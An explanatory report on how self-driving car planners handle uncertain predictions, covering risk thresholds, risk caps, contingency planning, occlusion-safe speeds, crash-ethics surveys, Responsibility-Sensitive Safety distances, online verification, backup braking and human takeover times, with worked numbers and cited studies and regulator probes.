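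The rule can choose the wrong action when the predicted probabilities are wrong. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 100 and a hard stop as a loss of 1, and the software estimates a 0.5% chance of a crash when the true chance is 5%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for driving on and 1 for braking, so it drives on. The true expected loss from driving on is 5. Over 1,000 such encounters, the vehicle would avoid 1,000 hard stops and have about 50 crashes.

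Overestimating the risk does much less harm. If the software reports 5% when the truth is 0.5%, the vehicle brakes, accepting a loss of 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. In this example, a tenfold overestimate therefore wastes 0.5 units per encounter, compared with 4 for a tenfold underestimate. An error that doesn't cross the threshold causes no loss, because the vehicle takes the same action. A robotaxi that reports 2% when the truth is 20% still brakes. Calibration matters most for errors that move a forecast across the threshold.

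A death is surely worse than 100 hard stops. If a crash is rated 10,000 times as bad as a hard stop, the threshold for braking falls to 0.01%, and testing a probability that small takes about 200,000 comparable encounters. Giving more weight to a death therefore makes it harder to check the probabilities a company's decisions depend on.

### Capping the risk

Expected-cost planning lets convenience buy risk. If the delay from braking were worth 6 units, the robotaxi would drive on at a 5% chance of a crash. A cap rules this out. The planner minimises the cost of delay and discomfort, but only among actions that satisfy

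P(collision | a) ≤ δ.

A company can publish δ, and regulators and the public can argue about it. Both are harder to do with a long list of penalties inside a planner.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) caps the risk of each path, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm on a scale from 0 to 1. A cap on probability alone would treat a scrape in a car park the same as hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph. In the paper's example, the car is not allowed to overtake some cyclists because the risk is above the cap and it can stay behind them instead. If no path meets the cap, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk until an acceptable path appears.

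Small risks also add up. Under a 1% cap, a car could accept a 0.9% chance of a crash 100 times, which would give it a 60% chance of at least one crash. With two judgements per mile, a limit of one harmful error per million miles would require a cap of 0.00005%, if every judgement carried the maximum allowed risk. A cap that low might rule out every option, including standing still in a traffic lane.

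### Preparing for the worst case

A planner can do without probabilities altogether. It lists the set S of futures it considers possible and chooses the action that minimises

max C(a, s) over all s in S.

A robotaxi that chooses the action with the least harmful worst result will brake here, because the worst result of driving on has a harm score of 100 and the worst result of braking has a score of 1. It brakes whether the predicted probability is 5% or 0.5%. If S, the set of futures it considers, includes what actually happens, and some action is safe in every future in S, the robotaxi will not crash.

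But if S includes every parked car pulling out and every pedestrian stepping into the road, the robotaxi never moves. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger's team cites it as the reason automated driving has to accept some risk.

Designers can keep the robotaxi from freezing by limiting S to the places a road user could physically reach in the next few seconds, or could reach without breaking the law. The robotaxi can then move, but how well it protects people depends on what the designers left out. A set that included only crossings at crosswalks would have excluded the path taken by the woman in Tempe. A conformal bound is a compromise, because designers use past prediction errors to size the set and accept a stated rate of failure.

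### Keeping a fallback open

The robotaxi has a third option, which is to ease off for a second and see what the other driver does. Contingency planning makes this part of the plan. The car follows one shared opening segment, then a different continuation for each forecast. *CoPlanner* (2025) writes the cost in the form

J = J_shared + R(J_branch 1, …, J_branch N),

where R combines the costs of the branches into one number. It could be their probability-weighted average or the worst of them.

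The planner must use the same steering and braking commands in every branch until the branches split. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this constraint is there because the car can't yet determine which branch will occur. Without it, the planner would brake immediately in the branch where the other driver pulls out and hold its speed in the branch where he waits, and a real car can't do both at once.

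Suppose easing off carries a loss of 0.2, and the other driver's intention is clear after a second. If he pulls out, the robotaxi brakes hard, which adds a loss of 1. With p at 5%, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25. The table compares this with the other rules, which here choose only between driving on and braking hard. The true probability is 5% throughout, and the cap is 1%.

| Rule | Software reports 5% | Real expected cost | Software reports 0.5% | Real expected cost |
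|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest future | Drives on | 5 | Drives on | 5 |
| Expected harm | Brakes | 1 | Drives on | 5 |
| Capped probability | Brakes | 1 | Drives on | 5 |
| Worst case | Brakes | 1 | Brakes | 1 |
| Fallback, average cost | Eases off | 0.25 | Eases off | 0.25 |

Much of the benefit comes from having a precaution that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. When the software reports a probability of 0.5%, the expected loss appears to be 0.205 for easing off and 0.5 for driving on, so the robotaxi still eases off. It would drive on only if the reported probability were below about 0.2%.

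The fallback also has to be physically possible. If the robotaxi holds its speed, it has about a second before it must brake hard. If it brakes gently for that second, at 3 metres per second squared, it has 41 metres left and needs about 29 to stop. It can then put off the decision for another 0.7 seconds. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long the car can wait and still be able to carry out either decision. It also reduces computing time by grouping similar forecasts into shared corridors without discarding any.

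Waiting helps only if the uncertainty clears up in time. If the other driver is still hesitating when the 0.7 seconds run out, the robotaxi needs one of the other rules. The plan also has no branch for a future that the predictor never listed. Slowing down may encourage the other driver to pull out, so the planner can't assume that p stays at 5% while the robotaxi waits.

### Driving past places the car can't see into

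A robotaxi can't track a person hidden behind a parked van or predict her movements. A planner that considers only detected road users assigns zero probability to her being there, so the robotaxi has to choose a speed that allows for people who might be hidden. In the Santa Monica collision, a vehicle hid the child until moments before impact.

A short calculation gives a safe speed. Suppose a pedestrian emerges from behind the van and needs T seconds to reach the robotaxi's path. If the robotaxi is close enough, it passes before she gets there. If it is far enough away, it can stop. It is safe at every distance if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in T seconds:

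vt + v²/(2a) ≤ vT,

which simplifies to

v ≤ 2a(T − t).

With a delay t of half a second and braking a of 7 metres per second squared, the highest safe speeds are:

| Gap between the van and the robotaxi's path | Adult walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 mph | None |
| 1.5 m | 18 mph | None |
| 2 m | 29 mph | 5 mph |
| 3 m | 51 mph | 16 mph |

Moving half a metre farther from a row of parked cars can therefore raise the safe speed by more than 10 mph. But the formula leaves out the robotaxi's length, so a pedestrian could still walk into its side.

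No speed is safe when a running child is one metre from the robotaxi's path. She reaches the path in a third of a second, before the brakes take effect, so the robotaxi can hit her at the speed it was travelling. A planner required to rule out every such collision could not drive past a parked car. It has to account for how likely such a child is to be there and how badly a collision would hurt her.

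Suppose slowing from 25 to 15 mph past a line of cars carries a penalty of 0.05 units, and a collision carries a penalty of 100 at the higher speed and 30 at the lower one. Slowing is worthwhile if the chance of someone running out is greater than 0.05/70, or about one in 1,400. The threshold is this low because the penalty for slowing is so small. It would be lower still if the calculation included the collisions that slowing prevents altogether. The chance may well exceed one in 1,400 outside a school at drop-off time and fall far below it on the same street at midnight, so the right speed depends on more than the speed limit.

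Similar reasoning applies at junctions where other vehicles may be hidden. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that places imaginary vehicles in the areas the car can't see, works out where each could go, and uses the result to set a changing speed limit. The planner calculates two paths together, one that explores the junction and one that retreats from danger. The paper reports safer and faster driving in simulation and at real junctions with blocked views.

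A car can also use the empty road it sees to work out how soon a hidden vehicle could arrive. If it can see that the last 30 metres of a side road are empty, a hidden vehicle moving at 15 metres per second needs at least two seconds to reach the junction. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a method that tracks where hidden road users could be as the view changes and plans for what the car may or may not see next. In a simulated scenario, this let the car drive less cautiously while keeping a guarantee against collisions. Any such guarantee depends on the limits assumed for other road users, so a scooter that comes out faster than the software allows for could still cause a crash.

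### From trolley problems to risks

Somebody has to choose the numbers in these calculations, including how heavily to weigh an injury to a passenger against an injury to a cyclist. The largest attempt to ask the public about such choices is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018).

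Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone. In each outcome, one group of one to five characters died and another survived. The site varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

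The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Respondents chose to take part, so they aren't representative of their countries.

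The website also forced people to choose a side. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a much smaller survey by Bigman and Gray that let people treat both sides equally. The share who favoured people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% preferred to treat all ages equally. Hölzer also found that, in the survey's supplementary data, 81.6% seems to be the share who preferred to treat larger and smaller groups equally, although a book by the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo reports it as the share who still wanted to save the larger group. If Hölzer is right, even the preference for saving more lives depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

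A more basic objection is that real cars can't predict with certainty who will die. Suppose staying in lane carries a 2% chance of killing five people and swerving carries a 10% chance of killing one. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 either way, so a preference for saving the larger group doesn't settle what the car should do. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. Awad and colleagues concede that it is technologically unrealistic to treat outcomes as certain, but say they needed to do so to keep the project manageable.

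Their best defence is that society should agree on principles before a dilemma occurs, however rare it is. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) adds that large fleets will eventually meet even extraordinary situations, and that someone must decide in advance what chance of collision is acceptable for a given harm. The question of acceptable risk arises on every trip, but the survey doesn't cover it because it never varied the probabilities.

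### Germany's rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote 20 rules, which became the basis of the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving. On dilemmas, the commission mostly advises avoiding them by having cars drive defensively, anticipate trouble and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If harm is unavoidable, human life should come before animals and property. The commission prohibits any distinction between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, which conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young.

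The commission prohibits offsetting one victim against another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It compares such programming to compulsory vaccination. Nobody knows beforehand whom a vaccine will harm, so a vaccine that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms.

The comparison works only if the programming lowers the risk for everyone equally. Suppose new software cuts passengers' annual risk of death from 80 in a million to 35, but raises pedestrians' risk from 20 to 25. The total risk falls, but a pedestrian has no reason to agree to the software. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

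### Planners that divide the risk

Geisslinger's team turned ideas like these into a working planner. For each possible path u, it estimates the risk Rᵢ to each of n road users and calculates

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk, J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and J_M is based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability. J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, with each rᵢ between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights w for society to decide.

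Suppose a robotaxi can overtake a cyclist in two ways. Passing close gives the cyclist a risk of 4 in a million and the passenger none. Moving out towards oncoming traffic gives the cyclist a risk of 2 in a million and the passenger 3 in a million. The close pass has the lower average risk (2 against 2.5) but the larger difference in risk between the two people (4 against 1). If the robotaxi weights the average and the difference equally, and all other terms are the same for both options, these two terms add up to 6 for the close pass and 3.5 for moving out, so it moves out.

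The researchers ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, while the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was lower under the ethical one. But the total harm to other road users in the resulting crashes was about the same. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react, so the experiment left out the responsibility term.

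*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirchmair and Paulo, in a critical comment on the planner, objected that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another. The overtaking example shows how they can conflict if we add a third path, on which the cyclist and the passenger both face a risk of 4. This path is worse for the passenger than the close pass and no better for the cyclist, but its cost is 4 + 0 = 4, compared with 6 for the close pass. The planner would therefore choose it over the close pass because it makes the risks equal, even though neither person is safer.

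Another problem with the printed formula for responsibility is that J_B divides the risks by n but J_R doesn't. With ten road users, the two terms combined give a negative weight to anyone whose rᵢ exceeds 0.1, so they reward extra risk to that person. Dividing J_R by n would fix this.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A robotaxi in another driver's blind spot may be sure of its next move, but that driver isn't. Their own planner estimates both the risk that others pose to the car, J_e, and the risk that the car poses to others as they would judge it, J_a. It then minimises the collective risk,

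J_c = (J_e + J_a)/2.

In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a planner that minimised only that risk (J_e), but lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others (J_a) gave the worst overall result, because it put the car at considerable risk for little extra benefit to them. The car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict what it would do, and otherwise slowed and waited for a larger one.

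These percentages describe calculated risk, not crashes. The researchers also set other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles didn't react to the car. The result is good evidence that a car can reduce the danger to others with only a modest disadvantage to itself, but the size of the benefit on real roads is unknown.

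### Total risk, the worst-off person or the law

The best argument for minimising total risk is that it saves the most people. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian tomorrow would have good reason to choose it. Kirchmair also argues that states' duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights gives harm minimisation a prominent role, potentially even where it means weighing lives against each other. The German commission does not accept weighing lives in this way.

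Those who put the worst-off person first can reply that a total doesn't show who bears the harm. The passenger chose the trip, benefits from it and has a car body for protection, while the cyclist has neither the benefit nor the protection. Companies also have a commercial reason to favour the people who buy their rides. These are strong reasons to check each group's risk separately, but they do little to justify looking only at the worst possible harm, because almost any path could kill somebody and a planner that ignored probability would keep the car from moving.

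The case for following legal duty is that other people can rely on it. Drivers and pedestrians can't see a robotaxi's weights, but they can learn that it keeps its lane, brakes and gives way. Kirchmair also argues that life-and-death choices belong to the law and not to manufacturers, and cites a Mercedes representative who said the company's cars would put their occupants first. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, is an example of such a law. It allows a car to swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause another collision, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage.

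Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral researcher, concludes that braking should be the default in a crash scenario because swerving adds risks that the software can't estimate well. Zoox's collision in Las Vegas, in which the robotaxi steered towards a car that had stopped, supports his conclusion. But braking is still a choice the software makes. Geisslinger et al. pointed out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021) that a trolley follows a set course if nobody acts, while a self-driving car's software calculates every path it takes, including the straight one.

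The law works best as a limit on what the planner may do. Among the legal options, the planner should choose the one with the lowest total risk, subject to a check that no group ends up worse off than with human drivers. The robotaxi in the overtaking example may not need this combined rule, because all three positions recommend staying behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which lowers the risk to both people. The positions disagree mainly when a company gives a lot of weight to avoiding the delay.

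Ethical weights also change ordinary braking. If the planner counts only half the harm to someone who is crossing illegally, a crash counts as 50 instead of 100, and the robotaxi brakes at a probability of 2% instead of 1%. That would be a harsh penalty for a child who runs into the road. If the planner doubles the weight of harm to people outside vehicles, it brakes for them at 0.5%. Each of these adjustments changes the threshold by a factor of two, but software that estimates 0.5% when the true probability is 5% is wrong by a factor of ten. A company that neglects the accuracy of its probabilities could therefore still hit the people its weights were meant to protect.

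## Adding safeguards that work when the prediction is wrong

A planner set to brake at a 1% chance of a crash won't brake if its software estimates the chance at 0.5%, even if the true chance is 5%. Engineers therefore add safeguards that don't use the planner's probabilities. Some keep a minimum distance from other cars or check each plan against everything a road user could do. Others brake when an obstacle gets too close, or rely on a person to step in. Each safeguard relies on an assumption other than the forecast, such as how hard another car can brake, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

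### A safe distance from the car ahead

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They concede that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. RSS requires that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume others will give you right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

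The minimum following distance comes from the rule about hitting someone from behind. Suppose a robotaxi at speed v_r is following a car at speed v_f, and the car ahead suddenly brakes at a_lead, the hardest braking RSS allows for. The robotaxi takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a_acc during that time. It covers

v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ²

and reaches a speed of v_r + a_acc ρ. It then brakes at a_own or harder, which takes at most another (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2a_own) metres. The car ahead covers v_f²/(2a_lead) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

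d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2a_own) − v_f²/(2a_lead),

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because RSS assumes that the car ahead may brake harder than the robotaxi. Once their speeds match, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

In this example, a robotaxi follows another car, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The robotaxi takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more, while the car ahead brakes at 8 or less. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are illustrative.) In the worst case, the robotaxi covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 46.2 metres while braking. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 31.6 metres.

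If the gap falls below the minimum, the robotaxi may keep accelerating at up to a_acc for the response time, but must then brake at a_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a robotaxi that does this never hits the car ahead. The robotaxi starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, there is still just enough room for the required response, so the robotaxi gets back to a safe gap or stops, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. With several cars nearby, the robotaxi calculates a limit on its acceleration for each one and obeys the strictest.

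*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for movement along a lane. It also converted the model into Python code while preserving the proof, then used simulation to look for places where the motion differed from the model.

The proof covers only traffic that stays within the chosen numbers. If the robotaxi keeps a gap of 31.6 metres and one of the numbers is wrong, it can hit the car ahead at a considerable speed:

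| What actually happens | Gap needed | Worst impact speed with a 31.6 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 36.6 m | 16 mph |
| The robotaxi can brake at only 4 m/s² | 43.2 m | 22 mph |
| The robotaxi takes 1 second to respond | 49.4 m | 30 mph |
| The car ahead hits something and stops dead | 56.6 m | 35 mph |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't depend on predicting that the car ahead will brake, but the robotaxi still has to detect the braking promptly. In this situation, an extra half-second of response time is more dangerous than weaker brakes.

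Assuming that rain weakens every car's braking can make the robotaxi follow more closely, because the formula depends on the difference between the two cars' braking. If the robotaxi can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road and its designers assume that the car ahead can manage no more than 5, the minimum gap falls to 28.2 metres. That gap could be too short if the car ahead has unusually good tyres and brakes harder than assumed.

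Assuming the worst about everything would avoid these errors, but it would reduce the number of cars a road can carry. At 45 mph, a car that treats the one ahead as already stationary needs a gap of 56.6 metres. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane with those gaps would carry about 1,170 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,970 at a gap of 31.6 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

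RSS also assumes that other drivers will help avoid a crash. For two cars approaching each other in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is the sum of the distances both need to stop, assuming the one on the wrong side brakes harder. If that driver is asleep, a robotaxi that followed the rule might still be in a head-on crash, although it would not be responsible under RSS.

### Agreeing on what to assume

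IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering body IEEE (2022), specifies which assumptions about other road users safety models such as RSS must consider. When one car follows another, for example, developers must consider how hard the car ahead might brake. The standard also covers other reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how fast people might travel and how long they might take to respond.

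IEEE 2846 does not set the values, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them. One company could assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, and another could allow for up to 10. If their other values were the same, their minimum gaps at 45 mph would be 23.3 and 36.6 metres. Conforming to the standard is therefore weak evidence that a car keeps a safe distance.

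The standard is still useful because it makes companies state their assumptions. An outsider can compare an assumed braking limit of 8 metres per second squared with recordings of how hard people brake. If one hard stop in 500 exceeds the limit, the assumption has a failure rate that anyone can discuss.

### Everywhere another road user could be

Reachability analysis computes every place another road user could be at each moment of the next few seconds. A car moving at speed v that can accelerate at up to a could have advanced by as much as

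vt + ½at²

after t seconds, and braking at once gives the shortest distance. Its reachable set is everything in between, widened to allow for steering. For a pedestrian who can turn in any direction, the set is roughly a circle. If she can run at 3 metres per second, its radius is 6 metres after two seconds, enough to cover the pavement and most of two lanes.

In the driveway example, the other car is moving at 1 metre per second and is 2 metres short of the lane. If it can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could enter the lane in 0.87 seconds. The reachable set includes both the path where the car pulls out and the path where it stops, so the 95% probability the predictor gave one of them does not affect the set.

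Relying on physical limits alone produces very cautious driving. The speed limit for passing hidden pedestrians, v ≤ 2a(T − t), also applies here, where T is how soon the other car could enter the lane. With T at 0.87 seconds, a delay t of half a second and braking a of 7 metres per second squared, the robotaxi couldn't pass the creeping car at more than about 12 mph. If the car in the driveway were stationary, the limit would be about 20 mph, on a road where other traffic is moving at 45 mph.

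The usual remedy is to limit the set to what the law allows. A driver leaving a driveway must give way, so that car's set ends at the edge of the lane and the robotaxi can keep its speed. But assuming that people obey the law removes protection for those who don't, such as the woman in Tempe and the driver who hit the Cruise car during its left turn.

Software can reduce this problem by no longer assuming that people will obey a law they have already broken. In the Cruise case, it could have widened the range of movements it considered possible for the other driver as soon as it measured that driver's speed at 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. This wouldn't help with someone whose first violation is stepping off the kerb in front of the car.

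### Keeping a safe stop ready

A car can use reachable sets to check its planner while it drives. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method. The planner proposes a path, and a separate program, the verifier, calculates everywhere that other road users could legally be. The verifier then searches for a way to follow the next short piece of the path and then reach a safe stop without entering any of those places. If it finds one, the car drives that piece and stores the stopping maneuver. If it doesn't, or runs out of time, the car carries out the last stopping maneuver it stored.

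Suppose the verifier in the driveway case uses the other car's physical limits. The robotaxi is travelling at 45 mph, is 60 metres away and needs 38.6 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. It covers 2 metres in each step of a tenth of a second. The verifier approves ten steps, which bring the robotaxi to 40 metres from the driveway. An eleventh would leave 38 metres, too short a distance to stop in, so the robotaxi carries out the stored stop and halts 1.4 metres short of the driveway. It would do this even if the planner assigned a 99% probability to the other driver waiting.

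Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. In one demonstration they paired it with a planner that ignored other road users, and the car still carried out only safe paths. This is a severe test, because such a planner makes far more errors than one with a mediocre predictor. However, the recorded road users couldn't react to the car. The method also guarantees only "legal safety", meaning that the car won't cause a crash as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

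How disruptive the method is depends on how often it has to take over. If 4,000 robotaxis each passed 50 waiting cars a day and the verifier intervened for one in 100, the fleet would make 2,000 unplanned stops a day. Many would involve hard braking, because the verifier lets the planner continue until the last safe moment. A planner that slows down early avoids most of these interventions, so good predictions remain valuable even when safety doesn't depend on them.

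Both RSS and online verification require the current positions of other road users. Neither can protect a person the sensors have missed unless the software also allows for the possibility of undetected people.

### A separate system that can brake

An independent braking channel is a second system that can stop the car even when the planner doesn't command it to. Ideally it has its own sensors, computer and power supply, and performs a much simpler task than the planner. It calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brakes hard if that time falls below a threshold. It can do this without distinguishing a pedestrian from a mattress.

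The threshold has to be short, or the car would brake for things it was about to steer round. Suppose it is one second to collision, and the brakes immediately slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 mph, the car stops 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle. At 40 mph, it hits the obstacle at 19 mph. On faster roads, this kind of channel therefore makes many crashes less severe but doesn't prevent them.

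How much it adds also depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the main system:

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main system has failed).

If the main system misses one hazard in 10,000 and an independent backup misses one in 100, one hazard in a million gets past both. But if the backup misses half of the hazards that the main system misses, one in 20,000 gets past both, which is 50 times as many. Testing the backup by itself wouldn't reveal this, because it would still miss about one hazard in 100 overall.

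Assuming that failures are independent can also make a system seem much easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving and propose to validate their sensing with roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the 3/n rule puts a sensing system's failure rate below about 3 in 100,000 per hour. Two independent systems that each failed at that rate would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If 1% of each system's failures had a common cause that affected both, the two would fail together more than 300 times as often.

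Crashes of Tesla's supervised cars provide evidence that a driving system and its safeguard can fail from a common cause. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching its driver assistance, called Full Self-Driving (FSD), from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time, it added software to detect when the cameras were impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, that raise doubts about this software. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

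Glare can prevent the system from both detecting the car ahead and warning that detection is poor, because both functions depend on the cameras. A human supervisor isn't a fully independent safeguard either, since low sun and fog affect eyes too. Tesla's analysis found that an updated warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for records about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't include the document's conclusions.

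Two networks that use different sensors can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same recordings. If those recordings included no pickup being towed backwards at an angle, neither a camera network nor a lidar network is likely to handle one. A simple distance check has an advantage here because it doesn't have to learn how pickups move, but it is more likely to brake for steam or a plastic bag.

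### When stopping is not safe

These protections all tend to make the car brake, and RSS includes little about whoever is behind. Under its simplest rule, the driver behind is responsible for leaving enough room, so a robotaxi could brake hard for no reason, injure a motorcyclist behind it, and still have followed the rule.

The danger depends on the kind of braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended a four-year inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low. The agency found that Zoox vehicles, however, had contributed to four collisions by braking hard. The findings are compatible because a driver in a Tesla can often cancel unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, and a brief loss of speed leaves the driver behind more time than a full stop does.

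Staying stopped can also be dangerous. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop. If a robotaxi halts in a freeway lane 60 metres beyond a bend, that driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve. Continuing slowly to the shoulder would usually be safer, as long as the robotaxi can still detect what is ahead.

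Pulling over was the wrong response in the Cruise dragging, where the car should have stayed where it was. A car therefore needs more than one stored fallback and a way to select the right one. It might pull onto the shoulder if a sensor fails, stay still if someone may be underneath, and drive off the tracks if it stops on a level crossing. Remote staff can help choose what a stationary car does next, but they can't help in the second before a crash.

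### How quickly a person can take over

Driver assistance and Level 3 systems both depend on a person who can understand the situation and act in the time left.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had been reading. At that speed, a car travels about 59 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. The longest times shouldn't be read as emergency reactions, because nothing forced these drivers to hurry, but the wide range shows why one average is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give.

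*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a mean of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation, though the average in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. A quick response can still be a bad one, since grabbing the wheel takes less time than checking whether the next lane is empty.

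Most of these experiments told the driver when to take over. A supervising driver often gets no such signal and has to notice that the car is about to do something wrong. Suppose a car waiting at a red light starts accelerating by itself at 2 metres per second squared. It reaches the cross traffic, 5 metres ahead, in 2.2 seconds. A driver with the mean response time from the experiments would react too late, even if an alarm sounded the moment the car moved.

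NHTSA is examining this problem in Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars ran red lights, in some cases apparently after stopping completely, and several did so at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Others moved into oncoming lanes, giving the driver little chance to intervene. The agency will assess whether such unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". These cases come mostly from complaints and crash reports, so they can't show how often FSD makes such mistakes or how often drivers prevented a crash.

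### Attention fades when the software is good

A supervisor who rarely has to act tends to stop watching, as Uber's test operator did in Tempe. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's older Autopilot system. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Most warnings lasted about three seconds before the driver nudged the wheel. Drivers learned to clear the warnings while doing other things, so a prompt response was poor evidence that they were watching the road. The group was small and the cars have since changed, but any check that drivers can pass without looking up has this weakness.

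Better software can make drivers less attentive, which offsets some of the safety gain. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an alert driver catches 90% of them, so one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times as good but the driver relaxes and catches only 20%, one goes uncaught every 125,000 miles, a reduction of only a fifth.

In October 2026 a 22-year-old Tesla driver hit a California Highway Patrol car. According to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, he told the authorities that he had fallen asleep while the car was in self-driving mode. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) notes that the Tesla had entered a four-lane closure and that reports differ on whether Full Self-Driving was active. The case doesn't establish how the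 software behaved, but if the driver's account is right, he couldn't act as a safeguard.

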